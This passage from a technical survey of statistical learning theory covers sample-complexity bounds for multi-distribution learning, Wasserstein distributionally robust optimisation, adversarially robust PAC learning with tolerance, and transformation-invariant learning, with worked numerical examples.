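The general guarantee follows from two bounds. Some hypothesis has an error of at most R* on every distribution, and therefore on every mixture. The learner's choice hₜ in round t is at least as good on that round's mixture, so its error there is also at most R*. The standard guarantee for Hedge covers the adversary's side. Over T rounds, the average error on any one distribution exceeds the average error on the adversary's mixtures by at most 2√(log K / T). Together, for every i,

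average over t of err(hₜ, Dᵢ) ≤ R* + 2√(log K / T).

The left-hand side is the expected error on Dᵢ of a predictor that picks one of the T hypotheses at random. For K = 50 and ε = 5%, the last term is small enough after about 6,300 rounds. In practice the players must also estimate the errors from examples, and most research on the problem has been about doing this without too many examples.

### How the agnostic gap closed

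Drawing new examples in every round is wasteful. There are about (log K)/ε² rounds, each using (d + K)/ε² examples, so the total grows as 1/ε⁴.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, found a way to use about two examples per round when the class is finite. In their version the learner also uses Hedge, and keeps weights over hypotheses instead of computing the best one. A single example from the current mixture is enough to update all these weights, because every hypothesis can be checked on it. The adversary needs one example from each of the K distributions, but these don't depend on the current mixture, so it can reuse them for K rounds. For a class of |H| hypotheses, the total is on the order of

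(log |H| + K log(K/δ)) / ε²,

and they proved that no learner can do substantially better.

Most classes of finite VC dimension are infinite, so to apply the method to them, the learner first needs a finite list that contains, for every hypothesis, a substitute close to it on all K distributions. Building the list takes about d/ε examples from each distribution, which adds dK/ε to the total. Awasthi and colleagues gave an alternative that avoids this term and uses about d/ε⁴ + K/ε² examples, but it needs fewer examples than learning each distribution separately only if K is larger than about 1/ε². They presented the gap as an open problem at a 2023 conference on learning theory.

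Two groups solved it independently by the end of that year. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, kept the learner that computes the best hypothesis in each round but let it reuse old examples. To measure every hypothesis's error on the current mixture to within ε, the learner needs about wᵢ(d + K)/ε² examples from each Dᵢ. Because it keeps old examples, it needs new ones from Dᵢ only when the weight wᵢ rises well above its previous peak. In total, it needs about (d + K)/ε² times the sum of the peak weights.

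In the example above, each of the two distributions peaks at a weight of 73%, so the sum of the peaks is 1.46. With K distributions, the sum could approach K if each took nearly all the weight at some point. Zhang and colleagues proved that it is bounded by logarithmic factors. A weight takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from about 1/8 to 1/4, and at most eight distributions can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time. The game lasts about log K/ε² rounds, so only about log K distributions can reach a weight of 1/4. The proof for smaller weights is longer and groups distributions whose weights rise together.

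*The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) reduces the number of rounds instead. Hedge needs fewer rounds when the K errors of each hypothesis lie in a narrow range. Peng first runs the 1/ε⁴ method with the coarser tolerance √ε, which takes only (d + K)/ε² examples, to find a hypothesis whose error is at most R* + √ε on every distribution. The algorithm then raises any error below R* − √ε to that value, so that all errors lie within a range of 2√ε. About 1/ε rounds are now enough, and the total falls to 1/ε³. Replacing the original method with this improved one lowers the power of 1/ε to 8/3, then to 5/2, and further repetitions bring it as close to 2 as desired.

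Raising the low errors could spoil the average that the proof relies on. To prevent this, Peng discards every hypothesis that does badly on some group of distributions with at least half the weight. Checking all such groups takes exponential time, whereas Zhang and colleagues' algorithm needs only ordinary empirical risk minimisation on weighted data.

The table compares these bounds for d = 100, K = 50 and ε = 5%, without constant and logarithmic factors. It leaves out Peng's bound, which is (d + K)/ε² times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of K/ε.

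| Method | Number of examples | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Each distribution separately | dK/ε² | 2,000,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + K/ε² | 16,020,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | (d + K)/ε² + dK/ε | 160,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + K)/ε² | 60,000 |
| Lower bound for any learner | (d + K)/ε² | 60,000 |

The constants in the proofs are so large that, with these values and δ = 5%, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues as written would draw at least 35 trillion examples. Like the earlier bounds for reweighting, the theorem describes how the number of examples grows and does not give a practical estimate of how many to collect.

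A later bound connects the realizable and agnostic rates. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, proved that about

(d + K)(R* + ε) / ε²

examples are enough. This is (d + K)/ε when R* is zero and approaches the agnostic rate as R* grows. In the example, it gives 3,000 examples for R* = 0, 3,600 for R* = 1% and 9,000 for R* = 10%.

### The price of a single fixed rule

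The predictor that errs on 22% of each distribution in the example chooses randomly between G and H. Used alone, G errs on 40% of D₂ and H on 30% of D₁, so to get 22% on both, the system must make a new random choice for every case instead of drawing one hypothesis at the start and keeping it.

The difference can be much larger. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) describes K distributions that each produce only one input, and K hypotheses that are each wrong on a different one of these inputs. A hypothesis chosen uniformly at random errs with probability 1/K on every distribution, while any single hypothesis always errs on one of the distributions.

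One way to remove the randomness is to take a majority vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the probability are wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the expected error of the random choice. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao use this to get a deterministic predictor with a worst-case error of at most 2R* + ε. This works well if R* is close to zero, but if R* is 30%, the bound allows an error of more than 60%.

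Zhang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a learner that must output a single hypothesis from the class needs on the order of dK/ε² examples in the worst case, as many as for learning each distribution separately. A learner that outputs a deterministic predictor using fewer examples must therefore be improper, meaning that it can output predictors outside the class.

Larsen and colleagues showed that finding even an improper hypothesis with small error on every distribution in the list is computationally hard in general. Their proof starts from a hard problem: given a table of zeros and ones, label each column + or − so that every row has as many ones under + as under −. They turn each column into an input and each row into two distributions. Both distributions are uniform over the inputs whose columns have a one in that row, but every label is + in the first and − in the second.

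As with the two hospitals that followed opposite conventions, the larger of a predictor's two errors is at least 50%. It is exactly 50% only if the predictor splits the row evenly. Flipping a coin for each case has an expected error of 50% on every distribution, so the randomised problem is trivial. A deterministic predictor with a worst-case error of 50% would solve the original problem.

With four inputs and the rows {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}, alternating the labels balances every row. With three inputs and the rows {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 1}, two inputs must share a label, so a deterministic predictor errs on 100% of some distribution. For large tables, no efficient method can even distinguish those that allow perfect balance from those that are far from it, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which few theorists believe. The result holds even if the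 learner knows all K distributions exactly and can efficiently minimise the average error over the class.

The proof depends on distributions that give opposite labels to the same input. Larsen and colleagues therefore studied label-consistent distributions, which can differ in how often each input appears but not in its label probabilities. Unlike the two hospitals with opposite conventions, hospitals that see different patients but follow the same diagnostic conventions would meet this condition.

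For label-consistent distributions on a finite set of inputs, they convert any randomised predictor into a deterministic one efficiently. For each input, the algorithm draws one hypothesis at random and always uses that hypothesis's label for the input. When no single input has much effect on the error, the lucky and unlucky draws nearly cancel out on every distribution. The algorithm uses about 1/ε² examples from each distribution to find the inputs that are both common and strongly tilted towards one label. It gives these inputs their more common label, which is the best choice for all K distributions because the labels are consistent. This adds about K/ε² examples in total, which leaves the overall rate unchanged.

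Larsen and colleagues left open whether deterministic predictors need more data than randomised ones in general if computing time does not matter. Results on a related problem, learning to predict probabilities that are accurate across many groups, suggest that the answer may depend on the exact guarantee. Deterministic predictors reach the best rate for a condition called multicalibration (the case studied in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026)). *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves that they need more examples than randomised ones for a weaker condition.

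### Label noise and the cost of checking

Real data often lie between the realizable and agnostic settings. Suppose one rule in the class gives the more probable label for every input in all K distributions, but each label disagrees with the rule with probability at most η, where η is below 1/2. For a single distribution, empirical risk minimisation then needs about d/(ε(1 − 2η)) examples, which is only twice the number needed in the realizable setting when η is 25%.

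One might expect K distributions to need about (d + K)/ε examples in this case. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, proved that this is false. With a noise rate of 25%, every learner needs at least on the order of

d/ε + K · min(1/ε², d/ε)

examples, even if it may return a different rule for each distribution.

The second term covers the examples needed to check a rule on each distribution. Without noise, about 1/ε examples are enough to detect a bad rule. With 25% noise, even the best rule appears wrong a quarter of the time, so a direct check takes about 1/ε² examples, as in ordinary agnostic learning.

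The learner could instead fit a new rule to that distribution and compare it with the original rule on the same examples. Wherever the rules agree, the noise affects both equally and cancels out, so about 1/ε examples are enough for the comparison. But fitting the new rule takes d/ε examples, which amounts to learning the distribution separately. This approach takes fewer examples than direct checking only if d is smaller than about 1/ε.

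To show that there is no better way to check, Hanashiro and colleagues construct a distribution with many rare inputs. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, it has 100 rare inputs with probability 0.2% each and one common input with probability 80%. In one version, the correct label is always 0. In the other, it is 1 on ten randomly chosen rare inputs. The rule "always 0" has an error of 25% in the first version and 26% in the second. A learner can either measure the overall error precisely or see the rare inputs often enough to find the ten exceptions.

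They then hide one such distribution among K, and the learner has to check all of them because it does not know where the hidden one is. Finally, they show that any successful multi-distribution learner could do these checks with only about K/ε additional examples, so it must itself have used enough data for the checks.

When the noise rate is the same for all distributions, a matching algorithm changes the number of examples needed for checking to K(ε + η)/ε². For ε = 5%, this is 20 examples per distribution without noise, 24 with 1% noise and 120 with 25% noise, again ignoring constants. Noise therefore adds relatively few examples as long as η is not much larger than ε.

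Hanashiro and colleagues also consider a stricter goal: coming within ε of the best possible error on each distribution separately. This is a form of the small-regret guarantee mentioned at the start. If the learner does not know these best errors, the lower bound gains a term of K√d/ε.

### How many rounds of sampling?

Sampling on demand takes time, because someone has to collect and label each batch before the learner can ask for the next. The algorithm of Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao may take as many of these rounds as it uses examples. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes about (log K)/ε² rounds, or about 1,600 for K = 50 and ε = 5%.

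In the 2025 paper on on-demand sampling, Haghtalab and colleagues asked how much of the saving remains with only a few rounds. In the realizable setting, r rounds are enough with about

(d · K^(2/r) + K) / ε

examples. Their lower bound shows that a factor of about K^(1/r) on d is unavoidable. With d = 100, K = 50 and ε = 5%, a single round needs about 100,000 examples, and about log K rounds need 3,000. A more elaborate version of their algorithm needs about 15,000 with exactly three rounds, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

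The lower bound uses distributions whose difficulty the learner cannot know in advance. Suppose d = 1,000 and K = 100. One distribution takes 1,000 examples to learn, ten take 100 each and the other 89 take 10 each. A learner with three rounds can draw 10 examples from every distribution, then 100 from each of the 11 it has not yet learned, then 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100.

With two rounds, it has to skip one of these steps. It can draw 10 examples from every distribution and then 1,000 from each of the 11 that remain, which takes 12,000 examples in total. Or it can draw 100 from every distribution and then 1,000 from the hardest, which takes 11,000. With only one round, it has to draw 1,000 from every distribution, which takes 100,000.

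In the agnostic setting, Haghtalab and colleagues reach the optimal sample size of (d + K)/ε² in about √K rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The number of rounds no longer grows as a power of 1/ε. They also studied an abstract version of the problem that covers most existing algorithms, and proved that the number of rounds it requires grows as a power of K. This does not rule out a method with far fewer rounds, but such a method would have to work differently from those algorithms.

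### When labels are the main expense

A hospital may have millions of stored scans but few that a radiologist has labelled. In active learning, the learner sees unlabelled inputs and chooses which to have labelled, and only the labels it requests count towards the amount of data it uses. It can reduce that number by requesting labels only for inputs on which the remaining plausible hypotheses disagree.

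How much this saves depends on the disagreement coefficient θ. To define it, we take all hypotheses that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of the inputs, and find the probability that at least two of them disagree on a random input. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this probability to r as r varies. For cut-offs on a line, θ is at most 2, because the cut-offs within r of the best one lie in a region of probability r on either side. In general, θ can be as large as about 1/ε, and then active learning may save nothing.

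Zhang and Zhou proved that, when R* is zero or much smaller than ε, about

θ(d + K) log(1/ε)

labels are enough, where θ is now the largest coefficient among the K distributions. Earlier work had a factor of dK in place of d + K. For d = 100, K = 50 and ε = 0.1%, the bound is about 1,000θ labels, compared with 150,000 for a learner that labels every example it draws.

The saving is smaller when R* is large compared with ε. The bound then becomes

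θ(d + K)(log(1/ε) + R*²/ε²) + K·R*/ε².

The last term does not depend on θ, and Zhang and Zhou proved that proper learners cannot avoid it. It has the same form as the number of labels needed for checking under label noise. Measuring an error near R* to within ε on one distribution also takes about R*/ε² labels. With R* = 10% and ε = 1%, this is about 1,000 labels for each distribution on the list, however well the learner chooses which inputs to label.

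## What if the test inputs can move instead of being reweighted?

If the adversary can move test inputs, a hypothesis with no errors on the training distribution can still have a large worst-case error. That error depends on how close the inputs are to the decision boundary, so two hypotheses with the same ordinary error can have very different worst-case errors. With a smooth loss, the known bounds for moved inputs shrink with the sample size at the same rate as the bounds for ordinary learning. With the 0–1 loss, there are very simple classes that no proper learner can learn, however much data it has.

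### The cheapest way to move probability

A transport plan from P to Q pairs each case z from P with a case z′, possibly chosen at random, so that z′ has distribution Q. The Wasserstein distance with exponent a ≥ 1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = min over plans of (E[dist(z, z′)ᵃ])^(1/a).

Setting a = 1 gives the average distance introduced earlier, and a larger exponent penalizes long moves more heavily. The uncertainty set is the ball of all Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

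Such a ball includes distributions with inputs that never occur in training, which reweighting cannot produce. Suppose the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and every test input is 0.05 higher. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.05, but the chi-square and Kullback–Leibler divergences are infinite because inputs above 1 have probability zero under the training distribution P. With a = 1 and the same radius, the adversary could instead move 5% of the inputs by a distance of 1, or 0.5% of them by a distance of 10.

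The radius is in the units of the distance, so the user has to decide what counts as a short move, including how to count a changed label. One example in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2018) counts a changed label as a distance of 1, which lets the adversary flip a share ρ of the labels when a = 1. In the other examples here, only the inputs move.

### A cap on every move

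The cost of a move need not be a power of the distance. Suppose a move of at most r is free and a longer one costs infinitely much. No plan with a finite cost can then move an input further than r, and the adversary does best by moving every input to its most harmful neighbour. The worst-case risk becomes

E[ sup { loss of h on (x′, y) : dist(x, x′) ≤ r } ].

Letting the test inputs move gives the earlier model in which each input has a set of permitted replacements, usually called adversarial perturbations. Under the 0–1 loss, the worst-case risk is the robust error, the probability that a random input has a point within distance r that the hypothesis labels wrongly. The adversary still chooses only a distribution, even though it seems to react to each test input, because its plan fixes in advance where each possible input will go.

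*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) also studies soft caps, where moves up to r carry no penalty and longer moves carry a penalty that grows with distance. The adversary can then exceed r if an especially harmful input lies just beyond it. The paper cites experiments in which training with soft caps made classifiers more robust than training with hard caps.

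### A price on distance

The dual form replaces the limit on the average cost with a price λ. For any plan within the budget and any λ ≥ 0,

E[ℓ(z′)] ≤ λρᵃ + E[ℓ(z′) − λ·dist(z, z′)ᵃ],

because the average of dist(z, z′)ᵃ is at most ρᵃ. The right-hand side can only grow if each z′ is replaced by the point that maximises the expression in brackets. The worst-case risk is therefore at most

λρᵃ + E[ max over z′ of { ℓ(z′) − λ·dist(z, z′)ᵃ } ].

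In this bound, each example contributes the loss of its most harmful neighbour, minus a penalty for the distance to it. Lee and Raginsky use an earlier theorem that the smallest value of the bound over λ equals the worst-case risk. To train against a Wasserstein ball, a computer can therefore search for each example's most harmful neighbour and then update the model on those neighbours.

For the 0–1 loss, let D(z) be the distance from an example z to the nearest input that the hypothesis would mislabel, so that D(z) = 0 if the hypothesis already mislabels z. The example then contributes max(0, 1 − λD(z)ᵃ). The adversary uses its budget to move the examples closest to the boundary and does not move the others.

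### Ten points on a line

Suppose the data consist of ten equally likely points. Those at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have label 0, and those at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have label 1. A hypothesis outputs 1 at or above its cut-off and 0 below it. Every cut-off between 4 and 8 has zero error on the data and on every reweighting of them. The table compares two of these cut-offs when inputs can move.

| | Cut-off at 4.5 | Cut-off at 6 |
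|---|---|---|
| Shortest distances to the cut-off | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Worst-case error, average move at most 0.2 | 20% | 10% |
| Worst-case error, every move at most 1 | 10% | 0% |

An average move of 0.2 over ten points lets the adversary move points a total distance of 2. Against the cut-off at 4.5, it can move the point at 4 by 0.5 and the point at 3 by 1.5, which causes two errors. Against the cut-off at 6, it uses the whole distance to move one point, which causes one error.

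The dual gives the same values. With λ = 0.5, the first term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. For the cut-off at 4.5, the two nearest points contribute 0.75 and 0.25, so the average over all ten points is 0.1 and the total is 0.2, or 20%. For the cut-off at 6, every contribution is zero, so the total is 0.1, or 10%.

If the budget rises to an average of 0.25, the adversary has 0.5 left after moving one point across the cut-off at 6. That is enough to move a quarter of the probability at another point, which raises the error to 12.5%. In *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) show that the worst case is a budget-allocation problem of this kind for any loss that is a maximum of concave functions. Some worst-case distribution for N examples then has at most N + 1 points, and they give a fast method to find it.

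If the test inputs can move by 0.2 on average, the cut-off midway between the two groups has the lowest worst-case error, but nothing in ordinary training favors it. So under the 0–1 loss, worst-case training can select a better hypothesis than ordinary training when inputs move, although it has no such advantage when the test distributions form a reweighting ball.

The exponent a matters as much as the radius ρ. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the labels change at 0.5, which is also the cut-off. With a = 1, moving all inputs within a distance w of the cut-off across it requires a radius of w² and produces an error of 2w. The worst-case error is therefore 2√ρ, which is 20% for a radius of 0.01. With a = 2 and the same radius, the error is 10.6%. If every move is instead capped at 0.01, the error is 2%.

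### Sample sizes for smooth losses

Lee and Raginsky analyse a learner that minimises the worst-case risk over a ball around the sample. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and M and changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that no two cases are further apart than some diameter B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess worst-case risk is at most

(48/√n) · (C + L·Bᵃ/ρᵃ⁻¹) + 3M·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

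Here C measures the richness of the class by how many hypotheses it takes to approximate all the others at each level of precision. The 0–1 loss violates these assumptions because it jumps at the decision boundary.

With a = 1, the bound doesn't depend on the radius ρ and falls as 1/√n, as in ordinary learning. With a = 2, the bound contains 1/ρ, so it becomes useless for very small balls, even though the problem approaches ordinary learning as the ball shrinks. The constants are again large. If L and B are both 1, getting the middle term alone below 5% takes about 920,000 examples with a = 1, and 92 million with a = 2 and ρ = 0.1.

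Ordinary training may be enough when the radius ρ is small. Suppose moving an input by a distance s raises a hypothesis's loss by at most Ls. Then its worst-case risk exceeds its standard risk by at most Lρ. If ordinary training outputs such a hypothesis, its excess worst-case risk is at most its ordinary excess risk plus Lρ, but more data cannot remove the Lρ term.

Lee and Raginsky also prove a bound that requires only one hypothesis in the class to have a loss that grows slowly with distance. This bound improves as the radius grows, the opposite of what happens with reweighting. They explain this using two hypotheses and training inputs uniform between 0 and 1. Hypothesis U has a loss of 1 everywhere. Hypothesis V has a loss of 0 for inputs below 1 and, say, 10 for all other inputs.

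Ordinary training always selects V. With a = 1, the adversary can push a fraction √(2ρ) of the inputs up to 1, so V's worst-case risk is 10√(2ρ). This exceeds U's when ρ is above 0.005. On a sample, the learner can reject V only if enough training inputs lie close to 1. With a larger radius, the learner can use inputs farther from 1, so it rejects V more reliably.

The number of input features affects these bounds mainly through the richness of the class. For squared loss and a predictor that applies a smooth function to a linear score, the bound on the excess grows as the square root of the number of features, so the sample size needed for a given excess grows in proportion to the number of features. For predictors built from a Gaussian kernel, one constant has an exponent that grows with the number of features. With ten features and inputs that extend one kernel width from the origin, a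 single factor of that constant exceeds 10²⁴.

Birrell and Shen removed the radius from the bound for exponents above 1 as well. Their theorem covers hard and soft caps, provided that the loss is bounded and smooth in the input and that the finite costs of moving an input have an upper limit. For a model with k parameters in a bounded region, trained on n examples with a loss that is also smooth in those parameters, the excess falls as √(k/n). With a hard cap, the class of worst-case losses is no harder to approximate than the class of ordinary losses, so their method gives the same bound as it would without an adversary. The bound is still far from practical. If the remaining constants equal 1, guaranteeing an excess of at most 5% takes more than seven million examples per parameter.

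They also treat an adversary who first reweights the data and then moves the inputs, with a joint limit on the divergence and the transport cost. For classification, their bound on the excess falls as 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor, even with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where reweighting alone can require exponentially many examples. The main reason appears to be an assumption that any input can move to any other with the same label at a transport cost of at most M. The adversary can then reach a rare region by moving common inputs there, without giving the rare ones enormous weights. In the Kullback–Leibler case, the bound contains a factor of at least exp(M) divided by the share of the rarest label, so it weakens quickly as M grows.

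### A class that no proper learner can handle

In ordinary learning with the 0–1 loss, a finite VC dimension d guarantees that empirical risk minimisation works. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this guarantee fails when an adversary can perturb each input, even with d = 1.

Their construction places errors near the training inputs but not on them. For a learner that will see 100 examples, it uses 300 inputs so far apart that their neighbourhoods do not overlap. Each hypothesis outputs 0 at 100 isolated points, each close to a different input, and 1 everywhere else, including on all 300 inputs. There is one hypothesis for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two hypotheses output 0 at the same point. The VC dimension is therefore only 1, because for any two points, either no hypothesis outputs 0 on both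 or no hypothesis outputs 0 on exactly one.

The data distribution is uniform over 200 of the inputs, all with label 1. One hypothesis has its exceptional points near the other 100 inputs, so its robust error is zero. The learner sees at most 100 of the 200 inputs and cannot tell which of the inputs it hasn't seen belong to the distribution. Whichever hypothesis it picks, on average at least 50 of the exceptional points lie near inputs in the distribution, so the average robust error is at least 50/200, or 25%.

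The same construction works for any sample size, and Montasser and colleagues combine the resulting classes into one that no proper learner can learn from any finite number of examples. The rule "always output 1" has no robust error on any of these distributions, but it is not in the class.

A natural class can also fail if the perturbation sets are strange enough. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* for linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin. They use perturbation sets made by combining pieces of a sphere, which they consider unlikely to occur in practice. If the perturbation sets are balls of a fixed radius, minimising the robust error on the sample works for linear classifiers and takes about as many examples as ordinary agnostic learning.

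### Learning with rules outside the class

Montasser and colleagues also gave an improper learner that succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets. In the realizable case it works as follows:

1. Take small subsets of about d training examples and, for each, find a hypothesis in the class that is correct on every permitted perturbation of those examples.
2. Combine such hypotheses by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the perturbed inputs that earlier hypotheses got wrong. The result is a majority vote that is correct on every permitted perturbation of every training example.
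3. Keep a small selection of the voters that still gives a correct majority everywhere.

The final rule depends on only a few training examples but is correct on every training example and its perturbations. Such a rule is unlikely to have large robust error on new data, because the examples it does not depend on act as a test set.

The number of voters depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses. It is the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which every possible pattern of labels is produced by some input. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs d·d*/ε examples in the realizable case and d·d*/ε² in the agnostic case. For linear classifiers d* is of the same order as d, but in general it can approach 2^(d+1). With d = 10 and ε = 5%, the realizable bound could reach about 410,000 examples, compared with 200 for ordinary learning.

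Papers up to 2025 describe this exponential dependence on d as the best known. Montasser's 2026 paper reduced it to linear using bagging, which trains hypotheses on many random resamples of the data and combines them by vote.

### Slack in the radius

Before that result, researchers had looked for smaller sample sizes by changing the goal. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, point out that users rarely know exactly which radius r they need. They therefore require the learner to withstand perturbations of radius r, but compare it with the best hypothesis at the slightly larger radius (1 + γ)r:

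robust error of the output at radius r ≤ smallest robust error in the class at radius (1 + γ)r + ε.

They call γ the tolerance. It concerns the radius and is separate from the tolerated error ε.

The ten points on a line show how this can weaken the guarantee. At radius 1.9, the cut-off at 6 has no robust error. With γ = 5%, the comparison radius is 1.995 and the cut-off at 6 still has no robust error, so the guarantee is as strong as before. With γ = 10%, the comparison radius is 2.09, which is too large for the gap between the groups, so even the best cut-off errs on one point in ten. The guarantee then permits an error of 10% + ε at radius 1.9, although the cut-off at 6 has no error there.

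In return, simple methods work. One moves each training input to a random point within distance (1 + γ)r of its original position, trains an ordinary hypothesis on the moved inputs, and gives each test input the label that the hypothesis assigns to most points within γr of it. Practitioners already used such methods, called perturb-and-smooth.

Without slack, such a method can fail even with only two inputs. Suppose the input −1 has label 1, the input 1 has label 0, and the adversary can move each by any distance below 1. Only a cut-off at exactly 0 is robust, and random perturbations almost never land there. With slack, this example is no longer a failure, because the learner only has to match the best error at the larger radius. That error is 50%, since every cut-off then fails on at least one of the two inputs.

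The general argument compares volumes. Let x be an input with m features, and let z be any point within r of it. The ball of radius γr around z lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x and fills a share (γ/(1 + γ))ᵐ of it. If the hypothesis is wrong on less than a third of this share of the larger ball, it is wrong on less than a third of the small ball around every such z, so the majority vote is right at every z. Smoothing removes the isolated exceptional points in the construction of Montasser and colleagues because they have no volume.

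However, ordinary training needs a sample larger by a factor of (1 + 1/γ)ᵐ to make errors this rare, up to a constant in the exponent for distances other than Euclidean distance. Ashtiani and colleagues avoided this with a second method that applies boosting before smoothing. Boosting reduces errors exponentially fast, so the sample size grows only linearly with m.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, then showed that boosting is unnecessary. The learner can choose the hypothesis with the smallest robust error on the sample at radius (1 + γ)r and smooth it. Their proof for the realizable case replaces the infinitely many points in each large ball with a finite set. By standard VC theory, about d/η points are enough to include an error by every hypothesis that errs on at least a fraction η of the ball. With only K possible perturbations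 per input, the VC dimension of the robust losses is at most about d·log K. K grows exponentially with m, so log K grows linearly. The learner never has to construct the finite set.

The table gives the number of examples in the realizable case for Euclidean balls, with d = 10, m = 10, γ = 10% and ε = 5%. It omits constant factors and further logarithmic factors.

| Method | Number of examples | In the example |
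|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, no perturbations | d/ε | 200 |
| No slack, boosting (2019) | d·d*/ε | up to 410,000 |
| Slack, perturb-and-smooth | d(1 + 1/γ)ᵐ/ε | 5.2 trillion |
| Slack, boosting and smoothing | d·m·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε | 4,800 |
| Slack, one robust hypothesis and smoothing (2025) | d(log d + m·log(1 + 1/γ))/ε | 5,300 |

In the agnostic case, the learner in the 2025 paper minimises the robust error only over the points of a grid, and gives each test input the label of its nearest grid point. This takes about d·m·(log(1 + 1/γ) + log m)/ε² examples.

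These bounds with slack are not always smaller than the bound without slack, because they contain the number of features m and it does not. For linear classifiers, d and d* are both close to m. The 2019 bound and the two smaller bounds with slack therefore all grow roughly as m², while the bound for perturb-and-smooth grows exponentially in m. Since the 2026 result on bagging, the clearest advantage of slack is that a learner can train a single hypothesis and smooth it.

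Smoothing still produces a predictor outside the class, and Ashtiani and colleagues proved in 2025 that slack alone does not make proper learning possible in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified classes, called regular, for which slack is enough. In a regular class, roughly, every point lies in some ball whose points all receive the same label, which rules out isolated exceptions. Minimising the robust error over slightly enlarged perturbation sets then works without smoothing. It takes about d·m/ε² examples, times a logarithm that depends on the size of the perturbation sets and the slack.

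### One transformation for all inputs

The adversary has less freedom if it must change every input in the same way. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, start from a set of transformations, such as rotations of an image. The adversary picks one transformation T and applies it to all test inputs, while the labels stay the same. The worst-case risk is the largest value of err(h, T(P)) over all T in the set.

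With the cut-off at 6 in the ten-point example, an adversary who can move each input by up to 2.5 pushes the point at 4 up and the point at 8 down across the cut-off, so the error is 20%. If the adversary must shift all ten points by the same amount, only one point can cross, and the error is 10%. This weaker adversary is a model of some real attacks, such as a printed patch that an attacker designs before knowing which images it will appear in.

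The learner minimises the largest average error on the transformed samples. To bound the number of examples, Montasser and colleagues treat each combination of a hypothesis and a transformation as a single rule, which first applies T to the input and then h. If these combined rules have VC dimension d_T, the learner needs about

(d_T + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples for an excess worst-case error of ε. With this many, the sample error of every combined rule is close to its true error, so the hypothesis that looks best in the worst case is nearly the best.

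For linear transformations, d_T may be no larger than d. Suppose each hypothesis multiplies the input by a matrix and then applies another function, and the class allows every matrix of that size. Transforming the input linearly first only changes the matrix, so the combined rule is already in the class. Rotations, shifts and masks of an image are all linear in the pixel values, so protecting against any number of them takes no more examples than the ordinary agnostic bound requires. Montasser and colleagues list convolutional networks among the classes covered, but their statement requires every matrix to be allowed, and a convolutional layer allows only matrices with a repeating pattern of weights.

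For transformations computed by a neural network, the combined rule is a deeper network, and d_T grows roughly with that network's depth times its number of parameters. In the worst case, d_T is arbitrarily large even when d = 1, and every proper learner needs a number of examples proportional to d_T. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether improper learners could do better, as they do when each input moves separately.

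A learner that can only call an existing training method can still handle a finite set of transformations. If some hypothesis is correct under all of them, the learner only needs to add every transformed copy of each example to the training data and train once. Otherwise, it can play the same game as in multi-distribution learning, with weights on transformations instead of distributions.

Under mild conditions, for any other distribution of inputs, there is a transformation that turns the training inputs into it. A rich enough set of transformations therefore allows every possible change in the inputs. But d_T is then infinite for any class with a non-constant rule, so the bound guarantees nothing.

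## What can be promised if any test distribution is allowed?

If the test inputs may come from any distribution, a learner that must always answer cannot guarantee an error below 50%, however much training data it has. A useful guarantee becomes possible if the learner may decline to answer, or if the user rules out highly concentrated test distributions. It is also possible if the learner sees the correct label after each prediction and the goal is to limit the total number of mistakes.

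### Why a learner that must answer can fail

In the previous section's example, the ten points on a line have label 0 from 0 to 4 and label 1 from 8 to 12. Cut-offs at 5 and 7 both fit all ten points, but they label an input at 6 differently. Whichever label the learner chooses for 6, it is wrong under one of the two cut-offs, and an adversary who puts every test case at 6 then produces an error of 100%. If the learner picks the label at random, its expected errors under the two cut-offs add up to 100%, so one of them is at least 50%.

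More data does not solve the problem. If the training inputs never fall between 4 and 8, the gap remains. If they are uniform over the whole range, the gap around the true cut-off shrinks, but with 1,000 examples it still covers about 0.2% of the range, and the adversary can put all the test cases there. Seeing the test inputs in advance doesn't help either, because a million unlabelled copies of 6 don't reveal their label. *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) notes that minimising the loss on the worst single input is generally impossible unless the learner has seen every input with its label.

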